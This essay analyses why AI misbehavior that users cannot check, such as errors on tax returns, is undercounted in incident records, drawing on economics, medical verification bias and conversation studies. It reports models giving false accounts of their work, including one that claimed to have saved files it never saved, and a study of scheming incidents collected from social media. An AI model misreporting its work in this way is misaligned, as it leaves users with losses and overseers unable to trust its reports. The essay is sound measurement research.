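# AI Misbehavior That Users Cannot Verify, and What the Observed Record Misses

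## What users see of a model's misbehavior, and what they can check

AI misbehavior is conduct by an AI model that departs from what its user or developer legitimately asked for. It includes misleading reports about the model's own work, such as a message that all tests passed when the model ran none. Most of what the public knows about misbehavior comes from cases that somebody noticed, through user complaints, news stories and published tests. The quality of that knowledge depends on which cases people can notice, and this varies widely between tasks.

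A shop owner asks a coding assistant for a small program that sorts her orders by date. When she runs the program, it crashes with an error message. She doesn't need to know how to program to see that something went wrong, and she knows within seconds which tool to blame.

The other request is for a tax return. Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on *TaxCalcBench*, a test of tax calculation built at the tax-software company Column Tax. One case was a single taxpayer with health insurance from a government marketplace. To work out the tax credit that subsidizes such insurance, the model had to divide the taxpayer's income by the federal poverty level. It used the 2024 guideline, $15,060, but the 2024 credit is based on the 2023 guideline, $14,580. So an income of $28,125 came out at about 187 percent of the poverty level instead of about 193, and the mistake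 spread to later lines without causing a crash. A taxpayer who looked up the 2024 poverty level to check would have found the model's number and wrongly concluded that it was right.

### From an occurrence to the record

The observed record consists of the cases of misbehavior that someone noticed and made known through complaints, ratings, forum posts, incident databases, news reports or published evaluations. A user's case enters the record only if the misbehavior occurs, someone notices it, that person attributes it to the model and reports it, and someone records the report where others can find it. Cases can drop out at each step, and the losses compound.

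Some cases do get reported. Shibu (2026), in *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes*, relays one from Bloomberg in which a chatbot advised that taxpayers need not report cryptocurrency income under $3,000. Three conditions helped this case get reported. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, contradicted the advice outright. The advice was a single, unqualified statement that a person could remember and trace to its source. And reporters were asking tax professionals about chatbot mistakes in the middle of the filing season.

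The poverty-level error has none of these advantages. If the IRS wrote to the taxpayer about it, the letter would cite a line on a form, and she might well blame herself or her insurer. If she did suspect the chatbot, it isn't obvious whom she would tell. Even organizations that plan to ask customers for feedback often fail to do so. Accounting Today's *IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers provided wrong answers to tax questions* describes an audit of the walk-in offices where IRS staff help taxpayers in person. On 19 of 22 visits to offices that were supposed to hand out satisfaction cards, the inspectors did not receive one.

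Recording can also fail when a chatbot's operator does collect data. The IRS introduced automated chatbots in December 2021, according to *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The auditors found 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions for which the chatbot gave too little information or did not recognize the inquiry, according to a summary in The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication. They also found that the IRS had set no performance measures for its chat applications, which it still classed as a pilot although millions of people had used them. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) adds that the data the IRS did collect were unreliable. Even if nobody suspects a help tool like this of misbehavior, its wrong answers could lead people to file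 wrong returns, and the IRS had no sound way to count those answers.

Published evaluations can record errors without a user complaint because the testers know the right answers in advance. The New York Times gave four leading chatbots eight fictional tax situations that a filing service had written to train its staff. The chatbots missed the correct refund or amount owed by more than $2,000 on average, according to *A word to the wise* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Times article. Such evaluations cover only questions whose answers somebody has already established.

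### Failure, error and misbehavior

A failure is any output or action that does not do what the user needed, whatever the cause. An error, or honest mistake, is a failure in which the model attempted what the user asked and got it wrong. Misbehavior requires the model to depart from the request itself. The crashed program and the wrong poverty level both appear to be errors. Most studies count failures without separating errors from misbehavior, so their failure rates are not rates of misbehavior.

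Errors and forbidden shortcuts are harder for an outside observer to tell apart than the definitions suggest. In another run, Bock and colleagues had Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, compute the tax on $26,000 for a head of household. The model took 10 percent of the first $16,550 and 12 percent of the remaining $9,450, for a total of $2,789. Most people think income tax works this way, but the IRS instructions tell anyone with taxable income under $100,000 to look the amount up in a printed table, which gives $2,792. The model may not have learned that rule well enough to use it, in which case the $3 gap is an error. Or it may have been able to apply the rule but used the percentages because they were easier, in which case the gap comes from a forbidden shortcut. Users can see the formula in the output, but it fits both explanations.

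A different ambiguity arises when a model lacks a fact. Columbia DAPLab, a computer-science research group, tests AI systems on tax returns with some of the taxpayer's information withheld. The system can get that information only by asking a simulated taxpayer specific questions. Suppose a system never asks about childcare costs and enters a plausible sum. It may have misread a document, which is an error, or it may have invented the figure and presented the return as complete, which is misbehavior because the user wanted her own costs on the form. She cannot tell from the return which happened, because the number is the same either way.

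Someone can show that one of these answers is wrong only by comparing it with the ground truth, the facts that determine whether an answer or a claim of completed work is correct. The verification cost is the time, money and expertise needed to establish those facts in a given case. For US taxes it is higher than many people assume. Bock and colleagues point out that the IRS maintains no calculation software of its own that could serve as an answer key, and human analysts had to write their 51 test returns by hand. (Column Tax sells tax-calculation software, so it has an interest in stressing this.) One household can usually get its return checked for a fee and some hassle. NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* notes that tax software or an accountant would probably catch many chatbot mistakes before filing. This limits the damage, but only for people who use such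 help as well as the chatbot.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists had terms for this problem long before chatbots existed. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished search qualities, such as the style of a dress, which a buyer can determine by inspection before purchase, from experience qualities, which she cannot. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives the taste of a wine as an example of an experience quality, because the buyer finds out by drinking it. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot judge even after use and has to take on trust.

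Car repair is the usual example. A customer whose car runs again knows the problem is gone, but not whether the car needed a new engine or a small adjustment. She may not even know which of them she got. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sorts what can go wrong into undertreatment (too little work for the problem), overtreatment (more work than it needed) and overcharging (a bill for work the mechanic did not do).

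Typical AI tasks include all three kinds of quality. A request to shorten an email has mostly search qualities, because the user reads the result before she sends it. Recipes and travel routes have experience qualities, and whether a program runs is another. Tax returns, answers about drug interactions and summaries of contracts that the user will never read have credence qualities. One piece of work often has several kinds. The shop owner finds out at once whether her program runs, but she may never learn whether it stores her customers' addresses safely.

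Recent results on tax returns show that a model can reach the correct final outcome while getting important fields wrong. Columbia DAPLab scores both the final outcome of a return and a set of individual fields that accountants marked as important. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model released in September 2026, got the final outcome right in 81.8 percent of cases. No model got every marked field right in more than 64.0 percent of cases. So in at least 17 percent of cases, Fable 5.1 reached the right outcome with at least one marked field wrong. Even a taxpayer who already knew her correct refund would not have found these errors by comparing it with the model's figure.

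Whether something is a credence quality depends on the buyer as well as the product. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, in which case there may be no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to receive one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family, though this may be partly because doctors want less surgery. Similarly, the wrong poverty level is a credence matter for most taxpayers, but someone who prepares these forms every spring would spot it quickly.

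The economic theory is about sellers who profit from deceiving their customers. That part doesn't automatically apply to a model's wrong answers, which need no motive. It applies most directly to the companies that sell access to models. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the credence-goods idea to paid language-model services, whose customers can hardly verify what they are paying for. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) puts models in the expert's role. It reports that in simulated markets, language models playing experts mostly set prices that made the cheap treatment the profitable choice whatever the customer needed, and the models playing customers stayed out of the market. Those were stylized games with explicit payoffs, very different from a person asking a model about a tax deduction.

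The customer's position does carry over. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, one condition for honest dealing is that customers can verify the type of treatment they receive or that a liability rule protects them from getting too little. Users of tax tools often have neither. Yadamsuren writes in *Transitioning Tax Law into Computational Systems* that most such software comes "as-is", that most users cannot inspect how it reached its result, and that the taxpayer stays responsible for the errors.

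### Knowledge, attention and time

A user may miss misbehavior because she lacks the knowledge to recognize it. Outdated advice is a common example. A tax professor told CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* that the IRS website has to keep rules from past years alongside current ones, so a chatbot may list deductions that no longer exist. Omissions are even harder to notice. RealClearMarkets' *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI* (2026) argues that a chatbot that answers only what a filer asks may never mention a credit she doesn't know exists. She then has no wrong statement to question. When an answer does contain a mistake, much of the rest is usually true. *Tax Agent Bench*, from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, grades each answer against a list of checks. Fable 5.1 earned between 73 and 88 percent of the available credit in the four categories where it led,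 but only 49.22 percent of its answers passed every check.

Lack of attention is a separate problem, and it has grown with the use of AI agents. An agent is a model run in a loop by a program that carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result, until the model finishes or time runs out. At Columbia DAPLab, the agent starts with an empty tax-return workbook and tools to inspect and edit it, can question the simulated taxpayer, and must finish within 30 minutes. The agent log records every command, tool call, output and message, step by step. A user who opened the log of the imagined childcare case could see, without any tax expertise, that the agent never asked about the costs. But she has the finished return in front of her, and she used an agent to avoid work like reading through a log.

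Sometimes even a careful expert couldn't check the model's answer, because the evidence does not exist yet. A tax refund that arrives on schedule does not prove that the return was correct, and the tax authority may challenge it long after the user has forgotten the conversation. Users face the same problem with advice on investments or a course of study, where the outcome takes years and has many other causes. A tax error can go unnoticed for several reasons at once, because the taxpayer may not know the rule, may not read the model's working, and may hear nothing for a year.

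Users may stay silent because they cannot reasonably check an answer, or because they could check it but don't. The Finance Buff, a personal-finance blog, put one 2026 tax case to the free version of ChatGPT and got $325, while the blog's own calculator gave $1,640. A user who has a calculator can make that comparison in minutes. Asking a chatbot the same question again takes even less effort. In NerdWallet's trial the repeated answers were inconsistent, which is a warning sign but doesn't show which answer is right. Skipping a check can also be sensible, for example when it would take an evening to resolve a $3 discrepancy.

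Some users notice a mistake but do not mention it in the chat. They fix it themselves or give up, so their transcripts look just like those of satisfied users. Unlike users who never noticed the mistake, they could describe it if someone asked.

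## Why the record would undercount what is costly to check

The argument that the observed record undercounts some misbehavior more than other misbehavior rests on these premises:

- Users notice a smaller share of misbehavior where checking costs them more.
- Nobody reports misbehavior that nobody has noticed.
- No other source of information makes up for the missing reports.

If they all hold, the record is least complete for the answers that are hardest to check. Anyone who uses it to compare two subjects or two years is then partly comparing how easily people could check the answers.

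A simple product makes the argument precise:

*reports = tasks × misbehavior rate × detection probability × reporting probability*

The detection probability is the chance that the person affected notices a given instance of misbehavior. The reporting probability is the chance that an instance she has noticed ends up in the record, which combines all the steps after noticing.

### Coding and tax in an invented example

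Suppose people give AI models a million coding tasks and a million tax questions. The models misbehave in 1 percent of the coding tasks and 2 percent of the tax questions. Users notice half of the misbehavior in coding, because they often see the program fail, but only 2 percent of it in tax. In both subjects, they report 2 percent of what they notice. None of these numbers comes from a study, and two of them are different in the last column of the table.

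| | Coding | Tax | Tax, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Misbehavior rate | 1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Cases of misbehavior | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Detection probability | 50% | 2% | 40% |
| Noticed cases | 5,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Reporting probability | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Reports | 100 | 8 | 8 |

The record holds 100 reports about coding and 8 about tax, so misbehavior looks 12.5 times as common in coding when it is half as common. Users are 25 times as likely to notice misbehavior in coding as in tax, which outweighs the twofold difference in how often the models misbehave. Each coding report represents 100 cases of misbehavior, and each tax report represents 2,500.

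In the alternative case, models misbehave in only 0.1 percent of tax questions and users notice 40 percent of the misbehavior. The misbehavior rate for tax is then a tenth of the rate for coding instead of double it, but the record still holds 8 reports. Even someone who knew the number of questions and the reporting probability could only work back to 400 noticed cases, and couldn't tell from the record whether those were 2 percent of 20,000 cases or 40 percent of 1,000. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because a hundred million questions would produce 800 reports either way.

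The 400 noticed cases do set a minimum rate of 0.04 percent, because users can't notice more misbehavior than occurs. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses incident databases as a lower bound for its estimates of harm.

In practice, nobody outside the companies knows the number of tasks either, which already makes comparisons between developers unreliable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI's models might behave worse than others, but the count might also be high because many people use ChatGPT and because incident databases rely on media coverage, which favors large English-speaking companies.

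The probability of reporting also differs between subjects, which probably worsens the undercount. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No single applicant has the means to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system. A chatbot that produces one shocking sentence in English is much more likely to enter a database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, finds the same skew toward acute and legally visible events. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report.

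### What happens to trends

Suppose the next generation of models misbehaves in 0.5 percent of coding tasks, half the previous rate. The models' work has also become more polished and users read less of it, so the probability of detection falls from 50 to 10 percent. Reports then drop tenfold, from 100 to 10, although misbehavior has halved. The number of cases that users never notice falls only from 5,000 to 4,500.

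Low detection alone would not distort a trend. If users always noticed 2 percent of the misbehavior in tax and everything else stayed the same, half as many reports would mean half as much misbehavior. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this in arguing that trends are more robust than absolute counts, since a stable bias cancels out. Anyone arguing that the trend is distorted must therefore also claim that detection or reporting has changed.

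The share of AI incidents that gets reported is likely to change over time, though the causes don't all push it in the same direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that public attention to AI brings in more reports, while routine use makes each incident less newsworthy. It suggests that growing underreporting is probably the stronger effect. Figures from AI companies have a different problem, because a company that spends more on finding abusive accounts will ban more of them even if abuse stays constant.

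Rising counts are just as hard to interpret. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched the social network X for screenshots and shared chats that showed AI systems scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that their users or developers did not want, or behaving in related ways. They counted 65 incidents in the first month of their five-month study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts on the topic rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion alone doesn't explain the increase. But new AI agents came out during the study, and more people used them. The researchers say they cannot separate a greater tendency to scheme from wider use or changed reporting.

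Mengesha and colleagues show how much measures of misbehavior can diverge. They estimated that US users had about 2.4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million in 2025, in which they sought support and a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. But the total number of conversations in which US users sought support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60 percent to about a third. In an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, they found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 after removing duplicates and general reports. So recorded cases tripled, while estimated failures rose by about two thirds and the failure rate fell by almost half.

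The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots and interpolate the missing months. The recorded cases are also much more serious than the typical conversation in the estimate, because they involved physical harm. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, though, the database holds a tiny fraction of the cases needed to calculate a rate. Harm that takes years to appear also distorts trends, because the latest years always look better than they will once that harm is recorded.

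### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem, called verification bias, for decades. To measure the accuracy of a cheap test for a disease, they compare its results with a reference standard such as a biopsy, which is invasive and expensive. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, doctors therefore tend to order the reference standard much more often for people whose cheap test came back positive. Begg and Greenes warned in *Biometrics* in 1983 that leaving out the unverified patients can seriously bias estimates of a test's accuracy.

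An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Of 10,000 people, 1,000 test positive, and all of them have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 300. Of the 9,000 who test negative, only 90 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 9. Among people who had a biopsy, the test caught 300 of 309 cases, so its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, appears to be 97 percent. But if the disease is as common among all 9,000 people who tested negative as among those 90, then 900 of them have it. The test therefore caught only 300 of 1,200 cases, and its sensitivity is 25 percent. In general, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, when only people who test positive get the reference standard (here, the biopsy), sensitivity looks too high and specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test clears, looks too low.

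The correction that Begg and Greenes proposed works mainly by scaling up from the 90 people, which requires an assumption about how doctors picked them. If doctors chose patients who had worrying symptoms despite a negative test, those patients were sicker than the others and the estimate of 900 is too high. The correction is also fragile when the verified group contains few missed cases, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* argues from simulations. If the 90 biopsies had found one case instead of nine, the corrected sensitivity would have been 75 percent, and if they had found none, it would have been 100 percent.

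Prostate cancer is a well-studied example. For years doctors recommended a biopsy only when a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) exceeded about 4 nanograms per milliliter, so they had little information about men below that level. Rinaa Punglia and colleagues estimated that this threshold may miss up to 82 percent of cancers in men under 60 and 65 percent in older men (reported in Karr, 2003, *Lowdown on PSA levels*). One trial recommended a biopsy after seven years to every participant without a cancer diagnosis, whatever his PSA level. According to *Operating characteristics of prostate specific antigen in men*, 5,587 of the 8,575 men in the placebo group had at least one biopsy. All of them had entered the trial with a low PSA reading, and 21.9 percent had cancer. Only about a fifth of the graded cancers were of the more aggressive grades, so a large number of missed cases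 doesn't necessarily mean an equally large amount of harm, and the same could be true of AI misbehavior.

Researchers often overlook verification bias in their own data. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review in which researchers had missed the bias in 26 percent of 145 investigations, and another that found it in 54 percent of 112 studies.

With AI models, the quick test is the user's own impression that something looks off, and the reference standard is whatever would establish the ground truth. Users mostly check answers that look wrong, so plausible wrong answers go unchecked. The observed record is less complete than the medical data. A hospital knows how many people tested negative and has biopsies for at least a few of them. The record of AI misbehavior contains neither the number of answers that aroused no suspicion nor a sample of them that somebody checked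 anyway. The Begg–Greenes correction can't be applied until someone collects such a sample.

### Missing because of what they are

Statisticians consider missing data most troublesome when the value itself affects whether it is missing. For example, if rich people decline to answer an income survey, the answers collected will understate incomes, no matter how many other people respond.

Medicine has a milder version of this problem. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that if doctors decide who gets the reference test purely from the initial test's result, the predictive values, such as the chance of disease given a positive result, remain unbiased. If doctors also use other information about the patient, those values become biased. A record of AI misbehavior would be closer to the milder case if users checked answers purely because they looked odd, since it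 would at least show how often odd-looking answers are wrong.

Misbehavior that includes a misleading report is closer to the income survey, because the report itself lowers the chance that anyone finds out, especially if it is convincing. In one case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to save some files. The model falsely claimed to have done so and confirmed it when the user asked twice. It had kept the material only in its working memory, and the user lost the data when the program compressed that memory. A user who never needed the files again would have had nothing to post, so the case would not have entered the record.

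### Does detection really fall as checking gets more expensive?

It is plausible that users tend to check answers less often when checking takes more time, effort or money, but the stakes also matter. A check is worthwhile if the loss it would avoid, multiplied by the chance that the answer is wrong, exceeds the time, effort and money it takes. Subjects that are hard to check, such as tax and medicine, often have high stakes. People may pay for a second opinion about surgery and never test a free recipe app. However, a fluent answer gives users little reason to suspect an error, so they may skip even an easy check.

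Users' accounts of their own habits fit this. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 senior computer engineering students about false or invented answers from language models. Nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about specific problems concerned wrong or nonexistent citations, which a student can often check with a quick search. Many students said they recognized a false answer because it was illogical, inconsistent or unexpected, and two said they couldn't identify such answers. But the survey has no independent record of the models' errors, so it can't show whether students mention citations so often because these errors are easy to check or because they are common.

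Wei Wu's *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes 22 incidents in which part of a personal assistant he built from language models failed while every automated indicator stayed green. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one of them, error messages got into the source material for a nightly summary, and the model turned them into a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The system had 4,286 automated tests, yet in roughly 70 percent of cases a person found the failure by looking at the output.

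Most of these incidents were technical errors, not misbehavior, and Wu concedes that he may be unusually attentive. His results partly support the premise, since the failures that went unnoticed longest were in places no test covered. They also complicate it, because plain reading uncovered most of the failures he knows about, though he can't say what it missed. His collection includes only failures that were eventually found, so the longest time a failure stayed hidden could be well above 60 days.

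### Other ways of finding out

Misbehavior that users miss can still become known if someone else finds it, and in difficult subjects that person is often a professional. Suppose that 30 percent of the tax answers in the invented example pass through a tax preparer who catches 90 percent of the misbehavior. Preparers then catch 5,400 of the 20,000 cases. But correcting a form is part of a preparer's job, and she has little reason to report the chatbot as well. If preparers report one catch in a thousand and everyone else behaves as before, the record grows from 8 reports to 11. Professional checking can therefore make a subject safer for users while adding very few reports to the record.

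Developers are better placed than anyone else to record incidents with their own systems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that they can collect comprehensive data, whereas public databases depend on what people publish or submit. Publishing such data can greatly reduce the undercount. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate that there were millions of failed conversations about self-harm only because OpenAI had disclosed how often users show signs of suicidal planning and how its models respond. As of May 2026, Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

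The law adds little for ordinary users so far. The EU's AI Act provides for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, but it does not require anyone to combine or publish the reports. California's law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to only a handful of developers. They cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, so they would not cover bad tax advice.

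Outside researchers can also search for cases that nobody sent to a database. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 698 incidents on X in five months, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news articles, had only a small fraction of them. Because this method starts from users' posts, it can find cases that someone noticed but did not formally report, but not cases that nobody noticed. Professional programmers may also be unable to share what they saw because their employers require confidentiality.

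The counts in these collections can't be added together to get a total either. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes only cases where the agent clearly acted against the user's intention. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues consulted it, compared with 1,460 in the AI Incident Database. The monitor's software sometimes files one event several times, but it also has a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for the nearly 700 cases from X.

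Other channels make up the loss where a developer measures a problem and publishes the result, or where testers already have the right answers. For many everyday questions, though, no other channel makes up the loss.

### Mistaken complaints

The formula so far assumes that every report is true, but users sometimes accuse a model that did nothing wrong. This adds a second term:

*mistaken reports = tasks without misbehavior × false-report probability*

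The invented tax example has 980,000 correct answers. If one in 100,000 of them leads to a mistaken complaint, the record gains about 10 false reports, more than the 8 true ones. Even a very low rate of mistaken complaints can produce most of the reports, because correct answers are so much more common than misbehavior that someone notices and reports.

Mistaken complaints are more likely when an answer is hard to check, because the user can't easily check her accusation either. For example, a taxpayer could make the poverty-level error from the tax-return test herself. If a chatbot correctly used the 2023 guideline for a 2024 credit, she might look up the 2024 figure and post in good faith that the chatbot's number was outdated. Most people who read her post couldn't tell that she was mistaken. Users are less likely to make this kind of mistake about a program that crashed.

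If mistaken complaints about tax were ten times as common, at one per 10,000 correct answers, they would reverse the comparison. In the alternative where models misbehave on only 0.1 percent of tax questions, the record would hold about 100 false reports and 8 true ones. Tax would look slightly worse than coding, which has 100 reports, even though models misbehaved a tenth as often on tax, so the record would overstate the problem in the subject that is harder to check.

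Mistaken complaints also weaken the claim that a database gives a minimum. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, so its count can include mistaken complaints. Even a perfect tax model would receive about 10 of these per million answers at the lower rate.

Strict screening removes false reports, but it also makes true ones less likely to enter the record. Shaffer Shane and colleagues started from 183,420 posts that a first filter had flagged as possible reports. Only 895, fewer than one in 200, scored at least 5 out of 9 for the strength of their evidence. Many of the others were probably jokes, misunderstandings or ordinary errors. But a claim without a screenshot, transcript or link could score no more than 2 points, even if it was true. This most affects misbehavior that is difficult to document, such as a model's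 failure to mention a relevant tax credit.

### What silence can show

Suppose a tax assistant has answered 10,000 questions and nobody has complained. At the rates of misbehavior, noticing and reporting first assumed for tax, it would have misbehaved 200 times, but the expected number of reports would be only 0.08. If reports arise independently, the chance of receiving none is about 92 percent. For an assistant that never misbehaves, the chance is 100 percent, assuming nobody complains by mistake. The lack of complaints is therefore only weak evidence that the assistant never misbehaves, with a likelihood ratio of 100 to 92.

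For coding, by contrast, a million tasks at the assumed rates should produce about 100 reports, so an empty record would practically rule those rates out. A lack of reports is evidence of good behavior to the extent that bad behavior would have been reported. Judging that requires an estimate of how likely users are to detect and report bad behavior, and the estimate has to come from outside the record, for instance from a sample of answers that experts have checked.

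Even without a precise estimate, one can calculate a range. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) applies the economist Charles Manski's method of finding which values remain possible given what the data leave out. The range widens as the unreported share grows. If between 0.01 and 1 percent of cases reach the record, then 8 true reports per million questions imply between 800 and 80,000 cases per million. That range runs from a rate that might be tolerable to one that would be alarming.

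For 60 days, Wu's assistant failed to back up to an external drive because the operating system was blocking access. The same block applied to the tools meant to find the cause, so they returned empty output, which the software mistakenly recorded as normal.

Few reports could also reflect little misbehavior, since developers may take more care with tax and medicine than with casual chat, or users may ask simpler questions there. Finding out whether models behave better or worse where checking is hard requires separate experiments. The record cannot show that a hard-to-check domain is safe, but this does not mean the domain is unsafe. It would be a mistake for a regulator to treat the 8 tax reports as evidence of safety, or for a critic to multiply them by 2,500 without having measured how much misbehavior users notice.

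## Failures that users let pass in conversation

A failure is invisible if the user gives no sign in the conversation that anything went wrong. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for such failures in 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT. They found that the model failed the user in some way in 62,557 of them. In 79 percent of these, the user didn't react to any failure. In 12 percent the user reacted, and the remaining 9 percent were mixed. For example, a user might correct a wrong fact but overlook that the model had dropped one of her requirements.

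The conversations come from WildChat, a public dataset of chats by people who got free access to ChatGPT and in return let researchers publish their chats with identifying details removed. They took place between April 2023 and May 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The study measures whether users reacted in writing to something that an AI annotator considered a failure. This can differ from whether users noticed misbehavior in several ways, most of which make the 79 percent too high as an estimate of what users miss. The detection probability therefore shouldn't be taken to be about one in five.

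### How AI models labeled the conversations

Potts and Sudhof had AI models label the 100,000 conversations in two stages because there were too many to read by hand. First, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 attached tags from a list of more than 60, such as "factual error", "silent assumption" or "user corrects AI". A model then used the tags to decide whether each conversation had failed, whether the user had reacted, and which pattern the failure fitted.

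Kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Annotators reached 0.84 on the type of failure when they saw only the tags. When they saw only the conversation, they reached 0.62 on the type of failure and 0.46 on the label "invisible". The 0.84 is therefore partly due to all the annotators starting from the same tags.

The tags vary in reliability. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the model, 0.49 for whether the model had made a factual error, and 0.20 for whether it had made an unstated assumption. Seeing that a user complained is much easier than seeing that an answer was wrong, even for the strongest models available at the time. The count of visible failures is therefore probably more reliable than the rest.

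Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are accurate. For an earlier version of the paper, the two researchers each read 100 conversations alongside the model's analysis and judged the labels to be good. They often found that the model had caught problems they had overlooked, and they note that reviewing a single conversation thoroughly can require extensive research. The annotators were far more capable than the models they judged, so their judgments carry some weight, but nobody established the ground truth for most of these conversations.

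The earlier version also shows how much the failure rate depends on the definition of failure. It covered about 169,000 WildChat conversations and counted a failure when the user's goal clearly wasn't met. By that standard, 18 percent of conversations failed, compared with 63 percent in the revised version. The invisible share was almost the same, at 78 percent. This similarity offers limited reassurance because it results mostly from conversations with only one user message, which made up about 63 percent of each sample.

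### Conversations with one message

If a user sends one message, reads the answer and leaves, any failure in the answer counts as invisible because she wrote nothing afterwards to show whether she noticed it. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several user messages, the share of failures counted as invisible fell from 79 to 50 percent.

These two percentages give a rough estimate of where the invisible failures are, assuming that every failure in a one-message conversation was labeled invisible. The table scales the result to 100 failed conversations.

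| | One user message | Several user messages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 58 | 21 | 79 |
| Mixed | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Visible | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

In almost three quarters of the invisible failures (58 of 79), the user had no chance to respond. So the headline number would change if conversations became longer or shorter, even if users noticed no more or less than before.

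In 30 of the 42 longer conversations, the user did not react to at least one problem. This count includes the mixed cases, which also contain an invisible failure. These conversations are the better evidence of how often users let a failure pass while they are still talking to the model, but they aren't a random sample. A satisfied user has less reason to write again, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) finds that later user messages often contain negative feedback, while positive feedback is rare.

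WildChat's users may also be unusual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that they differ enough from users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot that results from WildChat may not hold for the average chatbot user.

### Confident errors and answers to another question

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight patterns, which they call archetypes. Two are especially relevant to misbehavior that users can't verify.

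In the "confidence trap", the model presents incorrect information with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. The wrong poverty level from the tax-return test would be an example if a taxpayer copied it onto her form. The annotators looked for factual errors stated without hedging, invented details, and users who built on a false premise.

In a "silent mismatch", the model competently answers a question the user didn't ask, and the answer is plausible enough that nobody remarks on it. Suppose a user asks how to correct last year's tax return and gets clear, accurate instructions for filing this year's. She might not notice until she reaches a form that doesn't fit her situation, and by then she may have closed the chat.

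The most common archetype, the "walkaway", is much harder to interpret. In these conversations, the user stops replying while her goal is still unresolved. Annotators who saw only the conversation agreed on this label about half the time, with a kappa of 0.16. The earlier version of the paper defined the archetypes by fixed combinations of tags. In that version, the walkaway accounted for only about 6 percent of failures, and the most common pattern was a gradual or abrupt drift away from the user's goal. The archetypes usefully describe what can go wrong, but their relative frequencies depend heavily on the labeling method.

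Like most studies, this one doesn't separate errors from misbehavior. A silent mismatch departs from what the user asked for, but a misunderstanding would explain most cases. Some of the invented details might be misbehavior, but the labels don't identify which ones. Misbehavior might also be more or less visible than failure in general.

### Users who notice and say nothing

Some users who notice a bad answer don't mention it in the chat. For *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 test cases from 71,221 sessions in which users had given explicit negative feedback on a Chinese AI assistant. Only 11.5 percent of the cases contained a verbal complaint, and in 39.7 percent the user tried to rescue the exchange.

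Even if no case contained both, almost half contained neither. An annotator who read only the text could easily have labeled those failures invisible, although the user had noticed a problem and clicked a button to say so. The sample was filtered and balanced across tasks, so the percentages don't describe users in general, but they make it doubtful that the users in the silent half of the longer WildChat conversations were fooled.

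Users who give no feedback can also be satisfied. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found that only 1.25 percent of user messages contained positive feedback, since people often end a conversation once they have what they need.

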